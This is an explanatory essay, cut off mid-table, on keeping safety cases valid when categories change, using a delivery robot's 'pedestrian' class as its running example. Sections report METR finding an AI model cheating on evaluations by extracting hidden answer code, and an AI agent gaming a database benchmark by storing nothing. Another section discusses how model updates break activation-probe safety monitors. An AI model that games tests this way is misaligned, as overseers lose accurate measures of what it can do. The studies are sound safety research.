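Standards require engineers to keep safety cases up to date but leave the method mostly to them. *Survey on Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis in Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2014) reports 97 valid responses from practitioners in 28 countries, with aerospace the largest group. Respondents were asked how much tools helped them analyse the effects of a change to each of 14 kinds of document. For changes to assumptions and operating conditions, 68.1 per cent of those who could answer said that the analysis was fully manual, which meant reading documents and asking colleagues. That figure was the highest for any kind of document, compared with 56.1 per cent for safety cases and 31.5 per cent for source code. A revised definition of "pedestrian" is a change to assumptions and operating conditions, so it falls where engineers have had the least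 help from tools.

About 96 per cent of respondents had struggled to determine how a change affected the system's safety, and about 94 per cent had found too few recorded links between documents. Nearly 29 per cent said that changes in the evidence affected the safety case in few projects or none. De la Vara and colleagues take this as a sign that many practitioners may not be managing their safety cases properly, although they acknowledge that some changes in evidence do not affect the safety case. The survey is twelve years old and almost half of its respondents came through LinkedIn, so the percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

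Research tools have not solved this problem. Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed the literature from 2000 to 2020 in *Safety Case Maintenance* and found 65 papers describing 26 approaches. Nearly all the approaches flag elements that a change does not affect. Fifteen find only the elements that a change affects directly and do not trace its effects through the argument. Only two measure the size of an impact, and nine give no guidance on how to update the safety case afterwards.

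The most important finding for a change of ontology is that none of the 26 approaches handles a modified contextual assumption, so an engineer has to check by hand every part of the argument that depends on the assumption. Kelly and McDermid's tool is one of the 26, although their rules do cover context. But as the robot example shows, a rule that flags everything beneath the definition leaves the engineer with much the same checking to do.

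That job also has to be done more often for AI systems. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that they may change too quickly for people to maintain the argument by hand. Lee and colleagues propose a safety case pattern for systems that change continually, in which evidence has timestamps and automated links to earlier versions. An engineer could use these to see which test report is old, but not whether a claim that cites the report still means the same thing.

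### Narrowing the search

In *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce the number of false alarms. Their algorithm takes models of the old and new systems and marks each element of the safety case "revise", "recheck" or "reuse". An element needs revision if its text refers to something that has changed, and rechecking if it may no longer hold. They applied the algorithm to a car's powered sliding door after a design change that removed a redundant switch. Counting 2 units of work for a revision and 1 for a recheck, they calculated a total of 48 units. When they linked individual terms within each goal to the system's components, instead of linking the goal as a whole, the total fell to 28. They calculated the reduction in work for only this one of their six techniques, and only on a single textbook example.

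In their second technique, which applies directly to categories, an expert records which types of change matter to each link. Suppose the software describes the door as "open" or "closed", and an engineer adds a third state, "stuck". A goal about what happens when the door is open can stay as it is, but a goal about what happens when the door is *not closed* now covers stuck doors too and needs revision.

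The robot's designers could make the same mistake. For example, a rule might allow the robot to pass within 30 cm of anything that is not a pedestrian. If the engineers then took riders out of the pedestrian class, the rule would allow the robot to pass that close to a moving scooter. Searching the argument for phrases such as "not a pedestrian" and "all other objects" takes little effort and is worth doing whenever a category changes.

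The other four techniques are more routine. A consistent change of name, for example, requires an edit but no recheck, and a claim doesn't need to be re-examined when the evidence for it gets stronger.

Kokaly and colleagues say that their basic algorithm never misses an affected element, but the refinements keep this property only if the recorded links are complete and the experts' entries are correct. They also acknowledge that it can't yet detect when an addition to the system requires an addition to the safety case. The robot's safety case needs two such additions: a goal for how often the detector misses riders and a hazard entry for the rider who swerves and falls. Flagging only the elements that contain the word "pedestrian" would work even less well, because it would miss assumption A1, which the swerving rider undermines.

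Engineers can also do some of the work before any change arrives, by calculating how far each number can move before a claim fails. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases*, do this with fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine to cause a hazard. If $p$ is the current probability of a failure and $p'$ the highest value it can reach before the hazard exceeds its limit, its sensitivity score is

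$$\frac{p' - p}{p},$$

so a low score marks a failure that leaves little room for change.

A hypothetical aircraft braking system illustrates the method. Its computer must lose braking commands less than 3.3 times per 100,000 flights. A monitor that wrongly reports a fault can cause this loss by itself, but that failure scores only 39. A failure of the electronics in one of the computer's two channels scores 965. It happens far more often, but causes the loss only in combination with another failure.

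Jaradat and colleagues then write each result as a safety contract, which consists of a guarantee and the assumptions it needs. The monitor's contract guarantees that the hazard stays within its limit if only the monitor's failure probability rises, that probability stays below the calculated value, the failure remains independent of others, and the logic of the fault tree stays the same. As long as these assumptions still hold after a change, the team need not trace it any further.

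A contract for the robot could guarantee G4 for approach speeds of up to 3 m/s, which leaves 50 per cent headroom over the 2 m/s in the proof. An engineer who considered riders at 5.5 m/s would see immediately that the contract was broken. Often, though, a new category adds a branch to the fault tree instead of just changing a number in it. This changes the tree's logic, so the contract can't be used to tell whether G4 still holds. Adding the assumption that "pedestrian" has the meaning given in a particular version of the labelling guide would help, because the contract would then lapse whenever the guide changed.

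*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) proposes a similar method for evidence. Each item of evidence would list the inputs used to produce it, with their version numbers, so that a program could flag any item made from an outdated input. If the report on the 3,000 encounters listed version 3 of the labelling guide, the program would flag the report when version 4 was released. Jaradat and Graydon had not built or tested this when they proposed it.

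### Language models

Researchers have tried using language models for tasks such as drafting safety cases and finding defeaters, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) is about using the models to review GSN arguments. But as of October 2026, nobody seems to have published error rates for a model that traces a change through a safety argument.

The nearest figures are for requirements, the individual statements of what a system must do. *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (Etezadi, 2025) presents ProReFiCIA, a tool that uses a language model to find the requirements affected by a change. According to the paper's July 2026 version, the tool found 85.7 per cent of the affected requirements in an industrial dataset it had not seen before, missing about one in seven, and engineers had to review only 3.0 per cent of all the requirements. When the tool could also look up domain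 knowledge, it found 95.8 per cent, missing about one in 24, and engineers had to review 3.4 per cent.

Kelly and McDermid's rules make the opposite error, flagging too many elements, which wastes time. A tool that misses an affected element leaves a bad claim standing, and an engineer with a 3 per cent shortlist has little reason to check the other 97 per cent. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) warns against both over-relying on language models in safety engineering and rejecting them without good reason. A sensible compromise for now would be to let a model add elements to the list produced by a GSN trace, or rank the list by urgency, but not remove anything from it. *DRILS* (2026), on combining language models with graphs of the dependencies between requirements, still describes this use of the models as underexplored.

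### Assumptions nobody wrote down

All the tracing methods above depend on links that somebody recorded. Kelly and McDermid found that many safety cases leave context as assumed knowledge. They also point out that a goal structure contains only some of the dependencies and omits others, such as those between items of evidence. Jaradat and colleagues call implicit dependencies a major challenge. De la Vara and colleagues attribute the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 to poor management of changed assumptions and operating conditions.

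The trace revealed the problem with approach speeds because whoever wrote the robot's proof had recorded A2. Without A2, the definition at G1 would still have led an engineer to the proof, but the engineer would have seen a valid proof about any pedestrian and no reason to doubt it, and might well have cleared it.

The planner's prediction that pedestrians move at walking pace is a worse case. If a programmer keeps the planner running after the split by converting the new "rider" label back to "pedestrian", the planner will predict that a scooter arrives much later than it does. This prediction isn't in any element of the argument, so the trace can flag the entire diagram without leading anyone to it.

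For each definition, an author can ask what else must be true of the things it covers, such as how fast they move or how tall they are, and record the answers as assumptions. This catches many unstated assumptions, but it gives engineers more elements to check after every change and covers only what the author thinks to ask. An engineer who pictures a person on foot when reading "pedestrian" may not notice the assumption.

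Independent review helps with that, because an outsider may picture something else. Respondents to de la Vara and colleagues' survey named independence among the things that could improve impact analysis. Written reasons for "no impact" make the reviewer's task easier, since a reason like "pedestrians are slow" is easier to challenge than a bare tick. But reviewers from the same industry may picture the same things as the authors, and long experience may not help. In the survey, experience correlated weakly with how often people had difficulties, averaging −0.19.

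A language model's benchmark score would not show whether it could find such an assumption either. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) notes that studies comparing models often judge output by how well it matches human work. If the people who did that work overlooked the speed of scooters, a model that raised it would get no credit. When authors and reviewers share an assumption, the first sign of trouble is likely to come from outside the argument, such as a near miss with a scooter in the operating records that Kelly and McDermid want teams to collect routinely.

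## Which test evidence survives a change of categories

The trace cast doubt on solution Sn1, the report on 3,000 encounters, because the detector has changed and the log doesn't show who was riding. The company doesn't have to discard the report yet. Its engineers can restate the result for walkers and riders if they kept the recordings, annotators can tell the two groups apart in them, and enough of the people were riders.

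### Recounting the 3,000 encounters

If a log contains only the word "pedestrian" and a tick for each detection, nobody can tell from it which people were riders. With the video, annotators can watch each encounter again and mark the person as a walker or a rider. They should not see the detector's output while they do this, because they could easily put a borderline case, such as somebody pushing a scooter, in whichever category hurts the result least.

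The relabelled log describes the old detector, so the engineers have to run the retrained one on the same recordings to learn how it performs. This works because a detector's output doesn't alter the video. The same method wouldn't work for testing the whole robot, since a robot that braked earlier would have recorded different video.

Suppose that a detector misses each person with the same probability $p$, independently of the other encounters. The chance of no misses in $n$ encounters is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

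$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With any higher miss rate, a clean record would have turned up less than one time in twenty. If the annotators find 150 riders, and the retrained detector again misses nobody, the result divides like this:

| Group | Encounters | Misses | 95% upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
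| Walkers | 2,850 | 0 | 0.11% |
| Riders | 150 | 0 | 2.0% |

The detector missed none of the 150 riders, but the upper bound on its miss rate for them is twenty times higher than the bound for everyone. A single miss would have raised the riders' bound to about 3.1 per cent. If the safety target were one miss in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 encounters with riders and no misses. With one rider in every twenty encounters, that would take about 60,000 encounters in total, unless the testers sought out scooters.

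The pooled miss rate of 0.1 per cent was correct, but the rate for scooter riders could still be much higher, as it could for part of any class that is later split. This matters more if scooters become popular. If a detector missed 2 per cent of riders and no walkers, it would miss 0.1 per cent of all pedestrians when riders are 5 per cent of them, and 0.4 per cent when they are 20 per cent.

A company that has lost its recordings can still use this relation to limit how high the riders' miss rate could be. The overall miss rate is at least the riders' share times the riders' miss rate, so the riders' miss rate is at most 0.1 per cent divided by 5 per cent, which is again 2 per cent. But the company would need to know the share of riders in the test itself, and a street survey from another month is a poor substitute.

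Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If the 150 encounters came from ten people who rode past the robot repeatedly on one sunny afternoon, there might be closer to ten independent trials, and the bound would be 26 per cent. The encounters also have to resemble those the robot will have in service. And if the engineers test several retrained detectors on these recordings and release the one with the best score, the bound no longer holds for that detector, because it was selected partly by luck.

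Splitting a test into more categories weakens it in another way. Each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so with many categories at least one bound probably is too low. A simple correction is to divide the 5 per cent among the categories. With two categories this raises the riders' bound from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent, and with twenty each bound is about $6/n$ instead of $3/n$.

The engineers therefore need a criterion for when to stop splitting categories. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, borrow one, the uniformity hypothesis, from the testing of conventional embedded software. It requires that a test's result not depend on which case the tester picks from a category. If "30 to 80 km/h" is a good category for testing a car's brakes, the result should be the same at 35 as at 72. Wiesbrock and Großmann propose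 a statistical counterpart for machine learning, to decide when an ontology is detailed enough.

By this standard "pedestrian" is too coarse for goal G3 if the detector misses riders more often than walkers. The recordings give no sign of that, but they can't rule it out, because a detector that missed one rider in a hundred would still have a 22 per cent chance of missing none in 150 encounters. A category that is fine enough for one claim can also be too coarse for another. For goal G4, the stopping claim, "pedestrian" is clearly too coarse, because riders arrive faster.

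### Merged classes and moved boundaries

When engineers merge two classes, they need to weight each old class's miss rate by how common that class is in service. Adding up the old counts can give the wrong rate, because testers often collect extra cases of a rare group. Suppose a system missed 10 of 1,000 children and 1 of 1,000 adults in testing. The pooled miss rate is 0.55 per cent, but if only one pedestrian in ten is a child, the rate in service would be about 0.19 per cent. The engineers should therefore keep the separate counts after the merge.

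Merging the categories "adult" and "child" into "person" can also raise a detector's score without improving the detector. Calling a child an adult counted as an error under the old scoring rule, but after the merge both answers are "person", so the error disappears from the results. Comparing accuracy before and after the merge therefore requires rescoring the old outputs under the new rule.

When a category narrows, engineers drop the cases that no longer belong and recompute the bound with a smaller $n$. Widening a category takes more work. Suppose the labelling guide starts to count people sitting on steps as pedestrians. The old log contains no such encounters, because the annotators treated seated people as background, so somebody has to search the raw video for them. Any false alarms in which the detector reported one of these people as a pedestrian now count as correct detections.

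### Whether to relabel old data or label new data

A company with a fixed budget might rather spend it on new recordings than on relabelling old ones. Lin and colleagues compared the two choices for training data. In their experiments, which they call LECO, a network first learns coarse classes and then finer ones that split them. The budget covers a fixed number of labels in the new categories, either on the old images or on the same number of new ones. They used CIFAR100, a collection of small pictures of everyday things; iNaturalist, which contains photographs of wild species; and the two versions of Mapillary Vistas. The scores below are for networks that started from the weights learned on the coarse classes.

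| Dataset | Classes before and after | Relabel old images | Label new images | Label new images and also learn from the old labels | All images in new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 20 → 100 | 65.30 | 65.83 | 70.42 | 71.30 |
| iNaturalist | 123 → 810 | 71.26 | 73.64 | 84.34 | 84.51 |
| Mapillary Vistas | 66 → 116 | 29.05 | 30.39 | 31.41 | 31.73 |

For the first two datasets, the score is percentage accuracy, averaged over the classes. For Mapillary, it is the average overlap between the area the network assigns to a class and the true area. Filling in the last column would cost twice as much, because both sets of images need new labels.

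Relabelling old images and labelling new ones score about the same when the network trains only on the newly labelled images. Labelling new images does better when the network also trains on the old images with their old labels. If an old label gives only a coarse class, training can add up the network's probabilities for the finer classes within it and compare the sum with the label. The network can also predict fine labels for the old images, and the training procedure discards any prediction that contradicts the coarse label. With these methods, Lin and colleagues came within 0.2 points of the more expensive column on iNaturalist. They conclude that curators should always label new data, but they assume that labelling a new image costs no more than relabelling an old one, which leaves out the cost of collecting it.

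The method works less well when classes merge. In Mapillary, the curators also combined some old classes, such as "child" and "police officer", into a new class, "special subject", so adding up the probabilities inside each old class no longer matches the labels. On this dataset, the method did no better than training on the two sets of labels side by side (31.04 against 31.05).

Their advice applies to training but not to safety evidence. A network can learn from an image labelled only "pedestrian", but a tester can't use that image to count missed riders. A tester also can't use a label guessed by a network, because that network may have the same blind spots as the one under test. The delivery company could reasonably train on a mixture of old and new labels while paying people to relabel all 3,000 test encounters.

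The averages in the table also leave out most of what a safety case needs. If a network went from a perfect score to zero on one of the 810 species, the average would fall by only an eighth of a percentage point. The test set has about 4,000 pictures, or roughly five per species, and five correct answers out of five still allow an error rate of 45 per cent. Accuracy also counts every confusion equally, although a robot that mistakes a rider for a lamp post may hit somebody, while one that mistakes a walker for a rider only slows down too early.

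Muralidhara and colleagues break the average down by group of classes, which reveals some of these losses. Their experiments, called CLEO, are harder than LECO because the network can't use old data when it learns new classes. They ran seven experiments on three datasets, and in each they separately scored the classes that never split, the new classes produced by a split, and whatever remained in the parent class. They also propose a training method, MoOn. Ordinary methods for preventing forgetting penalise a network when its predictions differ from its predecessor's, so they would penalise it for labelling something a bicycle that the old network labelled a vehicle. MoOn instead adds the probabilities of "vehicle" and "bicycle" before making the comparison.

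In one experiment on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 cities, the network began with 7 broad classes and ended with 19. MoOn's average overlap was 39.31 out of 100, higher than that of the rival methods, but it scored 0.00 on "motorcycle", a rare class added in the last step. A network that learned all the classes together scored 41.08 on motorcycles, so the class was learnable. Someone who read only the average would not know that the updated network couldn't find motorcycles.

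Updating a network can also ruin its performance on classes whose definitions haven't changed, as the two Mapillary experiments show. Both began with the 66 old classes and ended with the same new ones. When the network learned all the new classes in one step, MoOn scored 26.72 on classes that never split and 19.47 on what remained of the split ones. When it learned them over ten steps, splitting one parent class at a time, those scores fell to 9.81 and 0.01. LECO suggests that a company that kept its old data could avoid much of this damage, but engineers still have to rerun the tests for all the classes after any retraining.

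### New errors behind a better average

Even a single class can hide a loss. Take an invented test of 10,000 images, on which an old detector makes 500 errors and its replacement makes 400:

| | New detector right | New detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old detector right** | 9,350 | 150 |
| **Old detector wrong** | 250 | 250 |

The error rate has fallen from 5 to 4 per cent, but the new detector gets 150 images wrong that the old one got right. Machine learning researchers call these negative flips, and the negative flip rate is their share of all test cases, here 1.5 per cent. If most of the 150 images show people with umbrellas, the robot has become more dangerous in the rain despite the lower overall error rate.

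Negative flips are common even when the categories stay the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights. Both classified 78.3 per cent of the ImageNet test pictures correctly, but their answers differed on 10.4 per cent. If half of the differences go each way, replacing one network with the other produces a negative flip rate of 5.2 per cent.

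Focal distillation lowers the flip rate by penalising the new network during training whenever its outputs differ from the old network's. The penalty is six times as heavy on examples that the old network got right. For two runs of a smaller network on the same data, this cut the flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, while the overall error rose slightly, from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks both before and after the update cut the flip rate further, to 1.70 per cent, but a product then has to run all 16. *ELODI* (2022) trains one network to imitate such a group, which lowers the flip rate while requiring the product to run only one model.

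Focal distillation and averaging networks both reduce the flip rate much less when classes are added. Yan and colleagues trained an old network on 500 ImageNet classes and a new one on 1,000, then tested both on pictures from the original 500. The flip rate was 8.05 per cent with neither method and 7.07 per cent with focal distillation. Averaging networks, which had cut the rate by almost three quarters in the earlier experiment, lowered it only to 6.72 per cent.

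In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) attribute negative flips, where an update turns a right answer into a wrong one, to narrow margins. A margin is the gap between the network's score for the right class and its highest score for any other class. Adding classes adds competitors and narrows the margins, so a small shift in the scores is enough to cause a flip. During training, they add a bonus to the scores of the new classes. This makes the new classes easier to learn and forces the network to separate the old ones more widely to get them right. To protect performance on the new classes, the network also learns from a second network trained on all classes without the bonus. On ImageNet the flip rate fell from 9.15 to 6.09 per cent with no loss of overall accuracy, but about one test picture in sixteen still went from right to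 wrong.

When a class splits, the engineers also have to decide what counts as a flip. Suppose the old detector correctly reported a rider as "pedestrian", and the new one reports the same rider as "walker". The new answer is still right when translated back into the old categories, but it is wrong in the new ones. For G3, the company should compare the detectors in the old categories, because that shows whether the robot still notices the people it used to notice. The new goal about riders and any rule that makes the robot slow down for them need scoring in the new categories.

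### When one scoring category decides the result

A single scoring decision can change the conclusion even when the outputs stay the same. METR (2026), an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, found this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

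METR's standard method is to count a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40. When METR discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to judge that the model isn't far ahead of its competitors.

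The safety case claim "the model cannot complete tasks longer than 50 hours" would have support under the standard rule but not under the other two. No rule is right for every claim. Marking a cheat as a failure makes sense for a claim about whether the model can do honest engineering work. It makes less sense for a claim about whether the model could cause harm, because an attacker wouldn't care that it broke the rules, though a trick that exploits a bug in a test may be useless anywhere else. The developer should keep the record of each attempt along with its label, so that if the definition of cheating later changes, somebody can recompute the result instead of repeating the evaluation.

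### Monitors that read a model's activations

Some safeguards depend on categories that the engineers never see written down. While a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a score, such as how likely the prompt is to be a harmful request. If the score reaches a threshold, the system raises a flag. Developers like probes because they take little compute. But the weights are fitted to one model's activations, and fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can change what those activations mean while the probe, its label and the safety case stay the same.

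Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways and applied the old probes unchanged. He measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. After quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3 per cent of cases. After fine-tuning, it fell that far in 43 to 54 per cent of cases. Across all the updates, falls of this size were most common for probes for personal information (57 per cent of cases) and least common for probes separating unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them (8 per cent). *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning a model to refuse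 harmful requests.

The information usually remained in the model. When Duan trained fresh probes on the updated activations, they recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC. He also tried a repair that needs no new labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. By his criterion this repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the criterion is lenient, since a repair counts if it recovers half of the lost AUC or brings the AUC above 0.70.

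Tsatsos (2026) reached a more optimistic result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to successors, some tuned to follow instructions and others trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC changed by no more than 0.027 on XSTest, a set of prompts in which alarming words also appear in harmless questions. This conflicts with Duan's findings less than it appears to, because Duan's most stable probe was the one he built from XSTest. Neither result is enough to conclude that a probe for personal information will survive. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of those that sounded harmful but weren't, so they partly detect alarming language.

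The position where a probe reads activations may also matter. In *Represented but misread* (2026), authorship probes transferred between base and fully trained models with little loss when they read activations at the text itself, but only partly worked at the position where the model forms its answer. Moving a probe to a different model is harder still. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes moved from a small model to a larger one worked reasonably well on most datasets, but failed on those about code and language until retrained.

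AUC compares scores only with each other and ignores the threshold, which matters more for a safety case than any of these differences. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUC stays the same while the system flags many more prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, and AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. Duan's criteria would not have detected a problem in any of the 18 comparisons.

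The most worrying case is an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2. After the update, the probe flagged far fewer prompts, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent. AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, so a safety case that cited it would have seemed almost unaffected.

Shire and Kim found that resetting the threshold on a stored set of harmless prompts restored the false-alarm rate in all nine comparisons of their first phase, without any new labels. The developer still needs labelled harmful prompts to measure how many the probe now catches. Duan's repair was less reliable at restoring the false-alarm rate. With one way of fitting the map, the rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases tested, and with another in 13 of 27. Shire and Kim also tested a quick check that estimates the new false-alarm rate from the average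 and spread of the scores on stored harmless prompts. In their first phase, it caught about 92 per cent of the damaging updates and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the others.

None of these repairs is enough when the hazard list changes along with the model. For this reason, Shire and Kim excluded successive releases of Llama Guard, Meta's model for screening prompts and responses, from their main comparison. If a developer adds a hazard, some of the stored "harmless" prompts may now count as harmful, and resetting the threshold on them would cause the system to let such prompts through. People have to relabel the stored prompts first and count how many fall under each hazard. If only 50 fall under the new hazard and the probe flags them all, the probe could still miss almost 6 per cent of such requests.

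## The gap between proving a model and proving its use

Unlike a test log, a proof does not need relabelling. The trace cleared the mathematics of the robot's stopping proof, but not assumption A2, that no pedestrian approaches faster than the speed used in the proof. The proof is therefore valid, but the robot may hit a pedestrian who approaches faster than that.

### From a theorem to a robot

Engineers prove theorems about a mathematical description of a machine. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) sets out what else they need before a theorem applies to the machine itself. The paper covers cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars, drones and robots in which software acts on the world through sensors and motors.

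Let $m$ be the model of the system and $x$ the material its engineers used at design time, such as training data and calibration logs. Let $w$ be the real system and $e$ the conditions it meets in operation. An abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$ is a property of $m$ and $x$, while an operational guarantee $G$ is a property of $w$ and $e$. The assumptions $A$ connect all four. With $\models$ now meaning "satisfies", the relation is

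$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \land (w, e, m, x \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G).$$

A proof supplies only the first condition. If the assumptions are false, the real guarantee may still hold. The robot may stop in time because of a safety margin or luck, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it to.

Suppose the company now runs a faster robot, with better brakes and a better sensor than the one in the earlier calculation. It travels at 2 m/s, reacts after 0.5 s, brakes at 2 m/s² and detects people 8 m away. Braking from 2 m/s takes 1 s, so the robot stops 1.5 s after it detects someone. It travels 1 m before the brakes act and 1 m while braking. A person walking towards it at 2 m/s covers 3 m in that time. Together they cover 5 m, so the 8 m detection distance is enough, with 3 m to spare.

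A rider at 6 m/s covers 9 m in the same 1.5 s, so the robot would have to detect her at 11 m. If it detects her at 8 m, they collide after about 1.04 s, while the robot is still moving at 0.9 m/s. This collision doesn't disprove the theorem, which is about people who approach at up to 2 m/s. The company was wrong to apply it to riders. Narrowing "pedestrian" to people on foot could make A2 true, but it wouldn't make the rider any safer.

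The formula depends on $A$ containing every assumption the theorem needs, and A2 is only one of them. The proof also assumes braking at 2 m/s². If wet leaves halve the braking, the robot takes 2.5 s to stop and covers 3 m, while a walker covers 5 m. The required distance is then the full 8 m, so no margin remains even though no rider is involved.

Published proofs often leave such conditions out. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024. They gave each assumption one or more tags, 637 in all. Of these tags, 53.8 per cent concerned modelling, such as the model's structure or fidelity, and only 8.5 per cent concerned sensing or perception. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees, although a robot that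 fails to detect an obstacle can hurt someone.

One exception in Li and colleagues' sample assumes a limit on how many sensor readings can go missing in any window of a given length, and proves safety only under that limit. An engineer can check this kind of assumption against operating records. Li and colleagues excluded research on human interaction with these systems, so their survey covers less about assumptions on human behaviour, such as A2.

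### Requirement, model and evaluation

In 1960, the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System mistook a moonrise for a massive missile attack, as Ladkin (1996) recounts in *Limiting Program Verification*. Smith (1985) makes the general argument in *The Limits of Correctness*, where he asks what would follow if somebody had proved that system correct. Proving a program correct means proving that it meets its specification. If the specification doesn't mention the moon, a program can meet it and still report the moon as missiles.

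Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, later made the same point in a column that the blogger egdaylight connects to Smith's essay. She wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into three gaps. The paper is about software that AI agents produce, but its definitions also fit the robot.

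| Gap | What fails to match | Robot example | Can a proof close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap | The written requirements and what the responsible people want | "Stops before contact" allows a rider to crash into a stationary robot | No |
| Model gap | The assumed environment and the real one | The model contains nobody faster than 2 m/s | No |
| Evaluation gap | The verdict of the evaluation and the truth within the model | The testers never tried two pedestrians at once, and the robot brakes for only one | Yes, if the proof system is sound |

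A proof closes the evaluation gap because it covers every case the model allows, not just the cases somebody tested. The engineers still have to trust the program that checks the proof. The other two gaps concern the proof's assumptions.

Narrowing one of these gaps doesn't necessarily narrow another. In a case that Krentsel and colleagues describe, an AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. It made the store about six times faster by storing nothing and regenerating the benchmark's predictable values when asked. The requirements didn't state that the store had to keep whatever its clients supplied (a requirement gap), and the benchmark used predictable values (a model gap). Less predictable test data would have made this trick fail, but the requirement would still have been missing.

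Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that the requirement gap or the model gap is closed. To certify that the model gap is closed, an engineer would have to show that the model omits nothing relevant, which reasoning inside the model can't do. If the robot's engineers add riders to the model, it may still omit something relevant, such as someone passing on an electric bicycle at 8 m/s. Tests on real pavements don't rely on the model, but some conditions are too rare or dangerous to test, and others don't exist yet.

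Small, closed problems are exceptions. A model of an 8-bit adder can contain all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and the requirement that the adder output the right sum can be complete. Even then, the certificate covers only the arithmetic. A claim about the circuit's timing or temperature would need a larger model.

The argument rules out certainty, which a safety case doesn't claim. The robot's company has to show that the risk is acceptable, which it can do with measured approach speeds and a margin. Crude models can also be very informative. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between design-time models and the world the "reality gap", but cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test.

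The philosopher James Fetzer went further in the 1980s, arguing that a proof could never guarantee what a physical machine does. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that this argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing altogether. He points out that $E=mc^2$ is also a mathematical theorem, and it has had dramatic effects in the real world. Paulson seems right. A theorem whose assumptions have been checked is good evidence, as the stopping proof was for walkers.

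The model gap is hard to manage because it can appear at any step between an idea and a product. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, use the term "deductive gap" for what can go wrong when engineers turn one description into another, such as an intention into a requirement. Each translation is faithful only under certain assumptions, many of them unstated, so a system can pass every check against its specification and still fail at its purpose.

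### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car's software contained a model of how each category of object moves, although the case involved no theorem. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software used that model as the car approached her at about 45 mph.

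The software had three main classes, "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "bicyclist", and a class "other" for unknown objects. It predicted an object's path from the typical goal of its class and its earlier positions. For example, it usually predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. An "other" object had no assigned goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions.

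| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and the left lane |
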